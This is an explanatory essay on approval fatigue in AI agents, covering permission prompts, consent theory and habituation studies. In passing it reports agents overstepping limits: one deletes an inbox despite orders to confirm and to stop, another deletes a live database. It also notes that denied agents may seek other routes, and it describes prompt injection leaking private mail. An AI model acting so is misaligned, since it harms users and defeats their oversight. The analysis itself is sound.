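# Approval fatigue and whether consent to each action stays meaningful

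## How software asks for approval, and why AI agents ask so often

An approval prompt is a request to allow or deny one action before it happens. A phone shows one when an app first tries to use the camera. A computer shows one when an installer tries to change system files, and many companies' login systems send one to an employee's phone when someone enters that employee's password. All of these prompts assume that the person knows whether anyone wants the action to happen, which the software does not know, and they help only if the person reads them. When prompts come often, people tend to stop reading and press whichever button lets them continue working. Attackers have exploited this, as in the 2022 breach of Uber. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in how carefully people check approval prompts as the prompts accumulate, whatever the cause.

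AI agents have made the problem larger. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Each request to run a specific operation, such as deleting a file or sending a message, is a *tool call*. A phone app usually asks for camera access once, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in an afternoon, so getting the user's consent to each one means asking hundreds of times.

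### One task through the loop

Suppose a programmer opens Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and types that the login page is rejecting valid passwords. The model cannot read or edit the files itself. It produces text, including structured requests that name a tool and give its inputs. The program around the model reads each request, decides whether to run it, and, if it does, adds the result to what the model sees next. The cycle repeats until the model makes no more requests.

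The model's first request is probably to read a file, which the programmer doesn't have to approve, because Anthropic requires approval for shell commands and file edits but not for file reads and searches. Running the project's tests takes a shell command, so when the model proposes it, the software checks its rules. Huang and Zhou (2026) describe the order in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. Deny rules come first and override everything else, allow rules come next, and the human decides whatever neither kind settles. Before checking any rules, Claude's software runs "hooks" that can allow or block a call, according to Anthropic's *SDK Permissions*.

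No rule covers the test command yet, so the work stops and a prompt appears. In Anthropic's example, the programmer sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`), and a question asking whether to proceed. "Yes" runs the command this one time. "No" blocks it, and the model has to propose something else. Some prompts also offer to switch to a mode where an automated reviewer decides instead of the programmer.

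The remaining option, "Yes, and don't ask again", applies beyond the current request. For a shell command, Claude Code writes a rule into a settings file, and the rule holds in every later session anywhere in that project. For a file edit, the answer expires when the session ends. Although the programmer was thinking about one test run, they have made a *standing rule*, a decision in advance about a whole class of actions.

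The program around the model has to enforce the pause for approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text that the model could follow or not, and the software did not enforce it.

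### Four moments at which a user can give permission

Software can ask for the user's approval at several points. The earliest is a broad grant at the start, as when a user connects an app to an email account and agrees once to a list of powers, which the app holds until someone revokes them. *Plan approval* comes next, after the agent has proposed its steps but before it begins. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, stops at this point for the user's comments. *Per-action approval* is the prompt in the middle of the loop. The last point is review afterwards, when the user inspects the finished work. Devin's checkpoint here is a pull request, a bundle of proposed code changes that a person reads before merging it into the project. Review afterwards suits work that someone can still undo, but it doesn't help with an email that has already been sent.

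A broad grant of permission is the least trouble for everyone, but designers don't stop there because it also allows actions the user didn't ask for. If a user asks an agent to clear out old newsletters and answer anything urgent, the agent needs permission to read, delete and send email. The same permission lets it delete a contract or forward a bank statement to a stranger. Yan compared ways of labelling tools by their consequences and found that the permission levels typical of account connections group quite different actions together and miss consequences that matter to users.

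Finer categories would help only partly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives two reasons why no user can settle everything before an open-ended task begins. First, new sub-goals turn up during the work and the agent replans, so the list of permissions it will need does not exist at the start. Second, many of the decisions depend on context. Whether it is safe to delete every `.tmp` file in a project folder, for example, depends on what that project keeps in them, which a list of forbidden commands cannot capture. As an example of a permission grant that went wrong, Wang, Li and Tian cite the coding company Replit, whose agent deleted a live database in July 2025. They trace the loss to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

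A user can also sensibly approve each of several tools and still end up approving a dangerous combination. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026), whose open standard connects agents to tools, point out that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. But if the agent can also read web pages written by strangers and send data out in the same session, an attacker can plant instructions in a page that lead the model to fetch private mail and pass it on. This attack, called *prompt injection*, works because language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read.

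Fixed limits set by the manufacturer fail differently, because one rule can't suit every user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a hypothetical product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would block a traveller who wants to book through a small specialist agency, and would still allow the product to share the details of someone who never wants them shared.

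A per-action prompt avoids much of this because it appears only once the exact command, file or recipient is known, so the user can judge a concrete case. I think that is a real advantage, and the argument for per-action approval depends on it.

 The price is one interruption for every case.

### What current products ask about

In a 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons, using public documentation up to April. Fifteen of the 21 products ask for approval while the agent runs. Sixteen let the user set boundaries, such as which folders or network addresses the agent may reach, and 14 let someone write rules. Most products combine these methods.

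Little research focuses on asking users for approval at run time. Only five of the 59 papers propose a mechanism for it. Michael and Roesner studied 21 research proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions and found that only three rely on asking the user during the task.

Wang and colleagues read the products' convergence as evidence that human participation is the more reliable foundation. That seems too generous. The same paper describes users of these prompts as "OK-button machines", and companies may ship a prompt because it is easy to build or moves a hard decision onto the user.

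Products differ in which actions trigger a prompt. Claude Code in its default mode asks for approval before running shell commands, the general-purpose agent Manus before running terminal commands, and ChatGPT's Actions feature before calling outside services. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands freely inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, and asks when a command needs access outside it. Other products ask when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, or when its estimated risk is above a threshold.

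Approval prompts usually let the user choose "allow", "deny" or some form of "always allow". A few tools offer more options, such as LangChain, a kit for building agents, which lets a person edit the action before approving it.

The content of the prompt matters at least as much. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that some prompts ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. Many coding agents show the raw command, which programmers can often judge but most other people cannot. Some products also explain the risk. The most detailed prompts show file changes line by line or lay out a whole plan, but they are used for file edits and plan approvals. Prompts about a single command, which make up most of what users see, tend to give the least information.

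Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents themselves in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in both its chat mode and its agent mode, which operates a remote browser. Four of the five relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, they could not set any permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required.

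The researchers also found that the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the setting for that action was "Needs approval". The browser's log showed the call marked as not requiring approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted a prompt every time could not get one. The researchers could not see inside these closed products, and the details may be out of date because the products change quickly. Still, a user of that setting could reasonably have believed that if no prompt appeared, the agent was doing nothing that needed consent.

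### What the Model Context Protocol asks for

Much of the traffic between agents and tools now runs over the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. Its fifth and current version came out on July 28, 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. The standard's wording on human confirmation therefore reaches many products.

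The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, states that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call. It also recommends that applications present confirmation prompts and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks of private data. In technical standards, a capitalised "SHOULD" is a strong recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. The specification also leaves each product free to choose how to involve the user.

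The overview drafted for this version of the Model Context Protocol specification sounds stricter. It says that hosts, the applications that users run, "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But the "must" is in lower case, and the overview treats such words as binding only when they are in capitals. It also says that the protocol cannot enforce principles like this one.

The two parts of the *Tools* text also disagree on how much to ask. One passage recommends confirmation for "operations", without qualification, and another for "sensitive operations". A developer who follows the first would ask users for approval much more often than one who follows the second.

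The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the supplier of a tool label it as read-only or destructive. An application might then skip the prompt for a tool that only reads, and show a dialog listing the files before a tool deletes them. The protocol's maintainers say the labels are most often used this way. They also warn that a dishonest supplier can label a tool read-only and have it delete files, so applications must distrust labels unless they have reason to trust the supplier. Many suppliers provide no labels, and the standard's default is then to assume that the tool changes things and may destroy them. An application that follows these precautions will ask about many harmless calls.

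### How many prompts a session produces

The number of prompts is the number of tool calls multiplied by the share that the software asks the user to approve. Suppose a session of 300 calls lasts two hours and the user spends ten seconds on each prompt.

| Share referred to the user | Prompts | Average gap between prompts | Time spent answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 8 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
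| 30% | 90 | 80 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 100% | 300 | 24 seconds | 50 minutes |

*Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) suggests that humans review 5 to 15% of calls, and the 5% row uses the low end of that range. The target is a design proposal with no measurements to support it. The 100% row assumes that a developer takes the overview's sentence about "any tool" literally and asks separately about every call. A product that allows file reads without asking but asks about edits and commands would fall between the two, depending on the task. Wang and colleagues say that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts in Claude Code, which fits the middle of the table, though they offer this as an illustration rather than a count.

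The last column probably understates the time that careful answers take, because ten seconds is enough to read `npm test` but not to work out what a long, unfamiliar command will do. It also leaves out the time a programmer needs to resume work after each interruption, of which there are 90 in the middle row.

"Always allow" quickly reduces the number of prompts when calls repeat. If 40 of the 90 prompts in the middle row concern the same test command, choosing "always allow" at the first one removes the other 39 and leaves 51. But the user then no longer sees that command, even if an attacker or a mistaken model has changed what the tests do. Sandboxes and automated reviewers also lower the referred share.

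## What makes consent to an action meaningful

When a programmer clicks "Yes", a coding agent runs the command whether or not the programmer has read it. The argument for asking before each action depends on the difference between a careful approval and a reflexive one, because only the careful one is clearly consent.

*Consent* is a person's decision, expressed to another party, to let that party do something it would otherwise have no right to do. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that people consent to an act under some description of it, and the description matters a great deal for software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks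 routine but runs whatever code the file contains. If that code uploads the user's passwords, a user who agreed only to run an installer has not consented to the upload, even though the same keystroke allowed it.

### Approvals that are not consent

In computing, *authorization* is the system's record that an agent may take an action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a digital credential, cryptographically tied to the user, that a website could check before dealing with their agent. The credential would show whose identity was used to grant permission, but not whether that person was paying attention. A standing rule can likewise authorize thousands of actions that the user never sees.

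*Confirmation* is a check against slips, such as a misplaced click. When someone empties the bin on a computer and the system asks whether they are sure, they have already decided to empty it, so a reflexive "yes" usually does no harm. An agent's prompt can look the same, but the model came up with the command and the user has not yet decided whether to run it. If the user says "yes" by reflex, nobody has decided on that command.

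*Acknowledgement* is a sign that someone has received information, such as pressing "OK" on a notice that the agent can make mistakes. It doesn't give the agent permission for any particular action. *Oversight* means watching what the agent does, with the power to step in. A company's security team can oversee an employee's agent without consenting to anything on the employee's behalf, and a user can consent to a task without watching the agent carry it out.

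The Model Context Protocol's documents call for both oversight and consent. A product that let users press "deny" would provide only oversight, not consent, if they never looked at the prompt.

### A person's own decision, or a procedure correctly completed

Medicine had this problem with signed forms long before software did. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) argue that people routinely confuse two meanings of "informed consent." The first is *autonomous authorization*, in which a patient or research subject intentionally gives a professional permission to do something, on their own authority, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. The second, which they call *effective consent*, is whatever satisfies the institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form before a witness.

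Autonomous consent and legally effective consent can each exist without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who has thought for years about giving a kidney to her twin sister and agrees to it after long discussions with the surgeons. The age of consent for surgery in her state is twenty-one, so her consent is autonomous but not legally effective. For the reverse case, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form is valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not.

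In almost every agent product, clicking "Yes" is effective consent because the software's rules count it as consent. The click may or may not also be the user's own authorization. Faden and Beauchamp confined the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, so applying their distinction to software extends it. They allowed that the idea could be broadened to any substantially autonomous authorization, and their everyday examples of such authorizations include hiring an agent.

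They also offer a way to compare consent rules. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer real ones and accepts fewer that are not real. Software that accepts an unread approval is accepting an authorization that is not real. An agent that has clear instructions to delete six named files, but still asks about each one, is treating a real authorization as missing.

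### The usual conditions

The bioethics literature usually lists disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and an actual decision, along with the mental competence to make one.

*Disclosure* gets the most attention, perhaps because it is the easiest to check. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) describes a 1982 survey in which only 26% of American physicians said that informed consent had anything to do with the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things. Yet disclosure isn't strictly necessary. A surgeon who needs an operation may already know all the risks, and a programmer who wrote a script doesn't need a prompt to explain it. Most people need the *material* information, meaning whatever a reasonable person would want to know before choosing. For an agent's action, that would normally include what will change, who will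 receive any data and whether anyone can undo the action.

The purpose of disclosure is *understanding*. Beauchamp and Faden warn against requiring complete understanding, which would make consent impossible, and against treating a signed form as enough, which would make it worthless. The right standard between these extremes is disputed. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that people need only understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to consent to. A regular user of an agent knows what the buttons are for and how they work, but a user who hasn't read the prompt fails even this minimal test because they don't know what the request is.

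*Voluntariness* rules out coercion and manipulation. Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree, so a deadline does not make an approval involuntary, though it does make the approval harder to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than preference or trust.

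Persistence is another kind of pressure. In 2019 testimony to the US Senate, titled *Policy Principles for a Federal Data Privacy Framework in the United States*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog compared apps that keep asking for access to a child who keeps asking for candy until the parent gives in. Agents can be similarly persistent even if nobody designed them to wear people down. If a user denies one command, the model may look for another way to get the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that this is often welcome, such as when the agent finds a way to finish the task without sensitive data. But a user who meant "don't do this at all" may see it as a serious breach of trust.

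The remaining condition is the decision itself. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish authorizing an act from mere assent, which is just going along with it. Someone who authorizes an act knowingly takes on some responsibility for it and gives someone else the authority to carry it out. A user who presses "Yes" only to dismiss a dialog box has not authorized the action in this sense.

### When digital consent works, and why it does not scale

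In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, Richards and Hartzog (2019) examine the circumstances in which companies ask for consent. They argue that digital consent is most valid when people rarely have to choose, when the possible harms are vivid and easy to imagine, and when people have the right incentives to choose consciously and seriously. The further a request falls from these conditions, the more suspect the consent. Richards and Hartzog call unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent "pathologies" that result from falling short of these conditions. They would keep consent but stop relying on it where it works badly.

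A bank's request that a customer approve a large transfer to a new recipient meets this standard well. The request is rare, the possible loss is easy to picture, and the customer has every reason to check the name. An agent's fortieth request of the afternoon to run a shell command meets it poorly, because the possible harm is hard to see in the command's syntax and the user's most immediate incentive is to finish the task. A single request from the same agent to delete a customer database might meet the standard well, so the standard is a much stronger objection to frequent, routine prompts than to prompts in general.

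Solove's objection goes further, because it would apply even if every request were a good one. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argued that privacy law expects people to manage their own privacy through a long series of individual choices, and that they cannot do it. *Murky Consent* cites a 2008 study by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, which estimated that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year. European law made the problem worse in one respect by requiring a separate opt-in for each purpose. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on that law, concedes that people who face many consent requests every day stop reading the questions, but it leaves companies to find a solution. Solove concludes that consent becomes less reliable as privacy law relies on it more.

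Solove says that his arguments are tailored to privacy, and part of his case depends on conditions that often don't hold for agents. Nobody can foresee what thousands of companies will infer from their data over the next decade, but a programmer can often tell what deleting a folder will do. The problem of having too many decisions to make does carry over directly. A programmer who runs three agent sessions a day, each with 90 ten-second prompts, would spend about 165 hours on them over 220 working days, which is not far from McDonald and Cranor's figure for privacy notices.

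Solove's 2013 argument that people should assess privacy harms cumulatively also has a close counterpart in approving actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows that an action can be acceptable in isolation and still complete something the user has forbidden. It also shows that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal this, so even a user who reads every prompt carefully could miss it.

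### The argument against per-action approval

These considerations combine into an argument that frequent approval prompts fail as a safeguard:

1. Consent to an act requires noticing that act, understanding it and deciding on it.
2. Frequent prompts make people stop noticing or stop deciding.
3. Many prompts cannot be understood even by someone who reads them.
4. So most approvals given under frequent prompting are not consent to the act.
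5. A safeguard that depends on that consent therefore gives little protection.

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical claims. The evidence for them includes *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), in which 3 of the 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traced 31 of 290 reports to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The two problems also compound. If a user stops to decide on half the prompts and can understand half of those, three-quarters of the approvals fail to be meaningful, although either problem alone would affect only half. The "most" in step 4 depends on proportions like these, so the argument is weaker for products that ask rarely or explain well.

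Premise 1 is conceptual, and three cases put pressure on it.

If a manager signs a stack of routine letters from a trusted assistant without reading them, it would be odd to say that the manager hasn't consented to sending them. The manager has agreed to an arrangement in which the assistant writes routine letters along familiar lines, and these letters fall within it. If one of the letters doubles the assistant's salary, the manager has signed it but plainly hasn't agreed to it, because the arrangement doesn't cover it. Faden and Beauchamp allow for this kind of consent, since a person can authorize broadly, within general guidelines, or narrowly, for one specific procedure. Premise 1 should therefore say that consent to an act requires a decision about that act or an earlier decision that covers it.

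On almost any theory of consent, signing a form you cannot see authorises very little. MDedge, a medical publisher, describes a woman due to have a caesarean who signed an electronic pad in her doctor's office, which placed her signature on a form she could not see. Among other things, the form said that she agreed to all procedures the physicians thought appropriate. She later accused the surgeon of sterilising her without consent.

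A patient who has a clear form and time to read it, but consents without reading it, is a harder case. Several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia think this consent is valid because the doctor gave the patient a fair opportunity to understand and choose. Many non-philosophers would probably agree. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) asked people about consent to sex, medical treatment and police entry. Participants were less likely to accept consent from someone who lacked the capacity to decide autonomously, but they accepted it as readily from someone who had that capacity and didn't use it as from someone who did.

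If a fair opportunity is enough, premise 1 is too strict and step 4 fails for any clear prompt that the user ignored. But while one readable prompt is a fair opportunity, it's less obvious that ninety in two hours are. The larger problem is that this defence only addresses whether the other party acted legitimately and whether the patient or user can complain afterwards. It doesn't make anyone more likely to catch a harmful request. A user could validly consent, in this sense, to the deletion of a year's work even though the prompt protected nothing. So step 5 can hold even if step 4 fails, as long as the safeguard depends on people actually checking.

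Finally, a user may reflexively approve a harmless command that they would have approved anyway, such as a test run. The request to fix the login page arguably covered running the tests, so the user did consent, but through that original request rather than the click. The same reflex would have let a harmful command through, so a long series of good outcomes doesn't show that the approvals contributed to them.

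### Relying on a good record

The manager's case suggests the most serious objection to the argument. Someone who has watched an agent do good work for months and now barely glances at its requests before approving them may be acting sensibly. They have decided to trust the agent, and that decision can itself be consent.

There is plenty of support for this. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorize a physician to make all the treatment decisions, although they think it uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that bioethicists usually frown on such blanket permission, but finds waivers that a patient can take back relatively easy to accept. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already delegate by ratifying rules rather than individual actions, and proposes that AI agents work the same way, within what it calls a *delegation envelope*.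 In the probabilistic version, the agent may take an action *a* without asking if

Pr(*a* satisfies the user's and the institution's conditions) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) measures how serious the action is and the threshold α never falls as seriousness rises. An agent might need to be 90% sure before renaming a draft and 99.9% sure before deleting one. The formula puts the reliance objection in a precise form, but someone still has to estimate the probability. If the agent's own model does it, the user is trusting the model's judgment of when to trust the model.

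An agent's record supports relying on it for the kinds of action the record covers, so 200 successful test runs are weak evidence of how it will handle email to strangers. The record also has to come from requests the user checked. If a user carefully examined 200 requests of one kind and found none that should have been refused, the true rate of bad requests could still be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, or four or five in a session of 300 calls. If the user approved those 200 without reading them, the record contains only the harms that someone happened to notice.

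Prompt injection can also make an agent's good record irrelevant, because the user's trust in the agent does not extend to whoever planted the instructions. The user's trust also cannot replace other people's consent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the case of bystanders who are affected by an agent's actions but have never dealt with it.

Broad permission can also cover actions that the person who gave it didn't foresee. Solove recounts how Netflix lobbied to change a US law that had required consent to each disclosure of a video someone had watched. The amended law allows one consent to cover everything a person watches for two years. A viewer who is happy to share most titles may tick the box without thinking of one they would rather keep private. To limit this risk, *Delegation Rights* (2026) requires permission to be explicit, specific to a task and revocable, with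 separate confirmation for actions such as irreversible payments, changes to security settings and deletion of important data.

It can also be unclear whether the user ever decided to rely on the system. Trust and exhaustion can produce the same series of rapid approvals, so a product that loosened its controls after fifty quick clicks could be mistaking exhaustion for trust.

Even when a user really does rely on the agent, that reliance does not justify per-action approval. If the user consented by deciding earlier to trust the agent with a class of actions, later prompts about those actions are redundant, and the user could have expressed the decision once as a standing rule. The result of Faden and Beauchamp's test for comparing consent rules depends on whether such a rule counts as consent to the actions it covers. Two hypothetical designs for handling 90 actions illustrate this. The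 first asks about all 90, and the user really decides on 20, leaving 70 empty approvals. The second has the user set a considered rule for 75 and asks about the other 15, of which the user really decides on 12, leaving 3 empty approvals. If only decisions about single actions count, the first design produces more consent (20 against 12) but also far more false consent (70 against 3). If the rule counts too, the second design produces more consent (87 against 20) and still produces less false consent.

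### What a prompt can do without consent

Premise 5 concerns a safeguard that depends on consent, but prompts may also protect people in other ways. They pause the agent, leave a record, and give the user a chance to stop. In a related debate in medical ethics, Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent* responds to the view that consent procedures serve several functions, and finds it compatible with treating autonomous authorization as the basic meaning of consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly suggests that disclosure might serve transparency and accountability even when it doesn't improve the patient's understanding.

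The pause has some value because it gives a user who notices the wrong folder name time to object. The legal scholar William McGeveran, whose work Solove discusses, defends this sort of "friction", arguing that deciding case by case makes people more inclined to think about each disclosure. Solove replies that friction causes consent fatigue. Both views are plausible, since a pause that makes someone think the first few times may only annoy them after dozens more.

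A log of approvals helps investigators reconstruct what happened, but the software could keep the same log without asking anyone. The entry "user approved" may even mislead readers into assuming that the user knew what they were approving. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people who used an interface built around the consequences of a pending action understood it better and decided faster than people who had the same evidence as a log. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, although the study was too small to be sure of that difference. The system's automatic gate, which did not depend on anyone's attention, sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects.

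The chance to stop can help people other than the user who sees the prompt. If a malicious tool triggers the same suspicious request for 1,000 users and 3% read it properly, about 30 people have a chance to spot the danger. If one of them does and reports it, the supplier can withdraw the tool. Premise 5 leaves out this benefit of asking. But the other 970 users have already clicked "Yes", and there is no such benefit when the harmful request is a one-off, such as a model's mistaken command to delete one person's files.

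## Habituation: why repeated prompts stop being noticed

A person can look straight at an approval prompt and click "Yes" without taking in its content. One cause is *habituation*, a learned decrease in response to a repeated stimulus. The response partly recovers when the stimulus stops for a while. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of habituation on people installing phone apps. At the start, participants installed 13% of the apps that the researchers had told them to refuse. Three weeks later, those who always saw the same style of warning installed 45%.

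### How habituation differs from habit and tiredness

Habituation is a decline in response caused by repetition rather than by tired senses or muscles, according to the standard 2009 definition quoted in *Habituation to pain*, a review of studies on healthy volunteers. *Learning in Plants*, a paper on the plant *Mimosa pudica*, lists the usual features. The response drops steeply at first and then levels off, and rapid repetition speeds up the drop. The response recovers after a rest but falls faster when the repetition resumes. Habituation also *generalizes*, meaning that getting used to one stimulus weakens the response to similar ones. A strong new stimulus can restore the response.

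Vance and colleagues cite evidence of habituation in organisms ranging from single-celled ones to people. Habituation saves energy by filtering out stimuli that have never had consequences. It works without conscious awareness, so users can't avoid it just by deciding to.

Several other processes look like habituation. In sensory adaptation, the sense organ becomes less sensitive, as when someone stops smelling the room they are in. In motor fatigue, the muscles tire. General tiredness weakens responses to everything, so researchers can test for it by showing people something new. A tired person responds weakly to the new thing too, while a habituated person responds about as strongly as they first did to the original prompt.

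Habituation is most easily confused with habit. A habit is an action that a cue sets off automatically, learned because it gets people something they want. *Making & Breaking Interface Habits*, a study of notification dialogs, describes interface habits as fast, automatic responses to stable cues. A programmer who reaches for the "Yes" key whenever a box appears has a habit, and has also habituated if they no longer take in the command inside the box. The two often occur together but may need different remedies. Moving "Yes" to another key would disrupt the habit but could still leave the command unread.

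### How the brain filters out a familiar prompt

Vance and colleagues explain habituation with dual-process theory. The first time someone sees a prompt, the brain forms a stored model of it, then automatically compares each later prompt with that model. If the two are similar enough, the brain suppresses its response and relies on the model, so the person examines the new prompt less closely. If they differ noticeably, attention returns. Each further match makes the model more stable, but time away from the prompts weakens it, so the response partly recovers.

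Brain scans show weaker activity when a person sees the same image again, an effect called repetition suppression. Neuroscientists still disagree about the cause. Neurons may need time to recover after firing, or the brain may predict the image and respond less to what it expects. Recent evidence suggests that both contribute. Either way, a prompt that looks like the previous forty gets a smaller response.

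In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues scanned the brains of 22 people as they looked at 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary software. Each of these images appeared six times, in random order, and another 20 screenshots appeared once. Activity in visual areas was still falling at the sixth repetition. The anterior insula, a region that researchers associate with anxiety, responded more to warnings than to ordinary screens, but its response to both declined at a similar rate. So people habituated to the warnings even though they recognised them as threatening.

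Meanwhile, activity rose in a network of brain regions that tends to be more active when people's minds wander. This is indirect evidence of mind-wandering, since nobody asked the participants what they were thinking about. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the images that appeared only once still produced stronger activity in almost every region. Participants kept answering a simple question about each image more than 94% of the time, so people can evidently keep responding while paying less and less attention.

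### Five days in a scanner

Vance and colleagues scanned people at the same time each day for five days to test whether habituation wears off overnight, which a single session can't show. They also used an eye tracker to record where people looked. They recruited 16 people but had to drop one because of a scanner fault. Each participant rated the severity of 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 whose appearance varied. Every warning appeared four times a day, mixed in with ordinary software screens.

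The five-day study varied its warnings with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. These were the four variations that had held attention best in *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016). In that paper's first experiment, brain scans of 25 people showed that their response to repeated warnings declined less when the warnings changed appearance than when they were conventional. A second experiment, which used mouse movements to measure the attention of 80 people on their own computers, had a similar result.

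Attention to the warnings fell during each session and over the week. Participants' eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but did not stop it.

Attention partly recovered overnight. In the eye-tracking data, each repetition within a day reduced attention by about 0.25 of a fixation (a point where the eyes settle), for a total drop of about 0.76 between the first viewing and the fourth. About 0.37 returned overnight, so roughly half of each day's loss carried over. By a rough calculation, four nights of this would produce a fall of about 1.6, close to the observed 1.75.

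It is less clear whether recovery weakens over the week. The eye-tracking data suggested that it does, but the brain scans did not confirm it. With 15 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also measured attention rather than decisions, and viewing 260 images a day in a scanner is unlike ordinary computer use.

### Three weeks of app permissions

For their second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store and told students that someone else ran it. Every weekday for three weeks, the students chose three of ten little-known apps, installed them on their own Android phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time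 or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting, and approving too many such apps could supposedly cost them course credit.

Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part on at least seven days. They saw 7,248 permission warnings, an average of 4.74 per student per weekday, and 2,695 of the warnings contained a forbidden permission. The warning kept the same design throughout for 55 students and changed every time for the other 47, drawing on 16 designs, half of them animated.

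Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students with the fixed design refused 55%, compared with 76% for those with changing designs. Across both groups, the figure was 64%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app, although this result was barely statistically significant.

Habituation may not account for the whole decline. Installing a risky app had no bad consequences, so students may have concluded that the danger wasn't real, which the researchers call the "crying wolf" effect. But the researchers point out that both groups had the same harmless experience, and the students who saw changing designs still refused more often. Because the designs were assigned at random, habituation explains the 21-point gap between the groups well. The comparison doesn't explain why refusals also fell by 11 points with changing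 designs, which could reflect crying wolf, boredom or habituation that the new designs failed to prevent. Ignorance is an unlikely cause, since students in the closing survey rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7, against 2 for the harmless ones.

### When one line changes inside a familiar box

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested whether people notice new text in a dialog they have seen many times. They paid online workers 50 cents to answer the same dialog as often as they could in five minutes, and 872 people finished. A line in the dialog showed how many times they had dismissed it, and "yes" was the only button that worked. Halfway through, that line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. Only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog did so the first time the instruction appeared, even though they would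 have received the same pay for less work.

A comparison group got the new instruction after only 22 dialogs and did no better, so people had already habituated by then. Highlighting the line in yellow on black barely helped, with at most 20% of people responding immediately. The designs that worked better disabled "yes" until people had waited or interacted with the line, such as by sweeping the mouse across it or retyping it. With those designs, between 44% and 74% responded immediately.

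Everyone in that experiment had already seen many dialogs, so it couldn't show how much habituation had reduced attention. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), adding groups who had seen few dialogs. With the ordinary dialog, more exposure cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text were just as effective after more exposure.

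These experiments are quite artificial. The dialogs were about nothing participants cared about, and the task rewarded speed. People annoyed by the delays might also have tried "no" just to escape them. The 14% figure is a poor estimate of how often people would notice a dangerous request in ordinary work. The threefold drop is more informative because it comes from comparing people doing the same task.

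### Habituation to ordinary notifications

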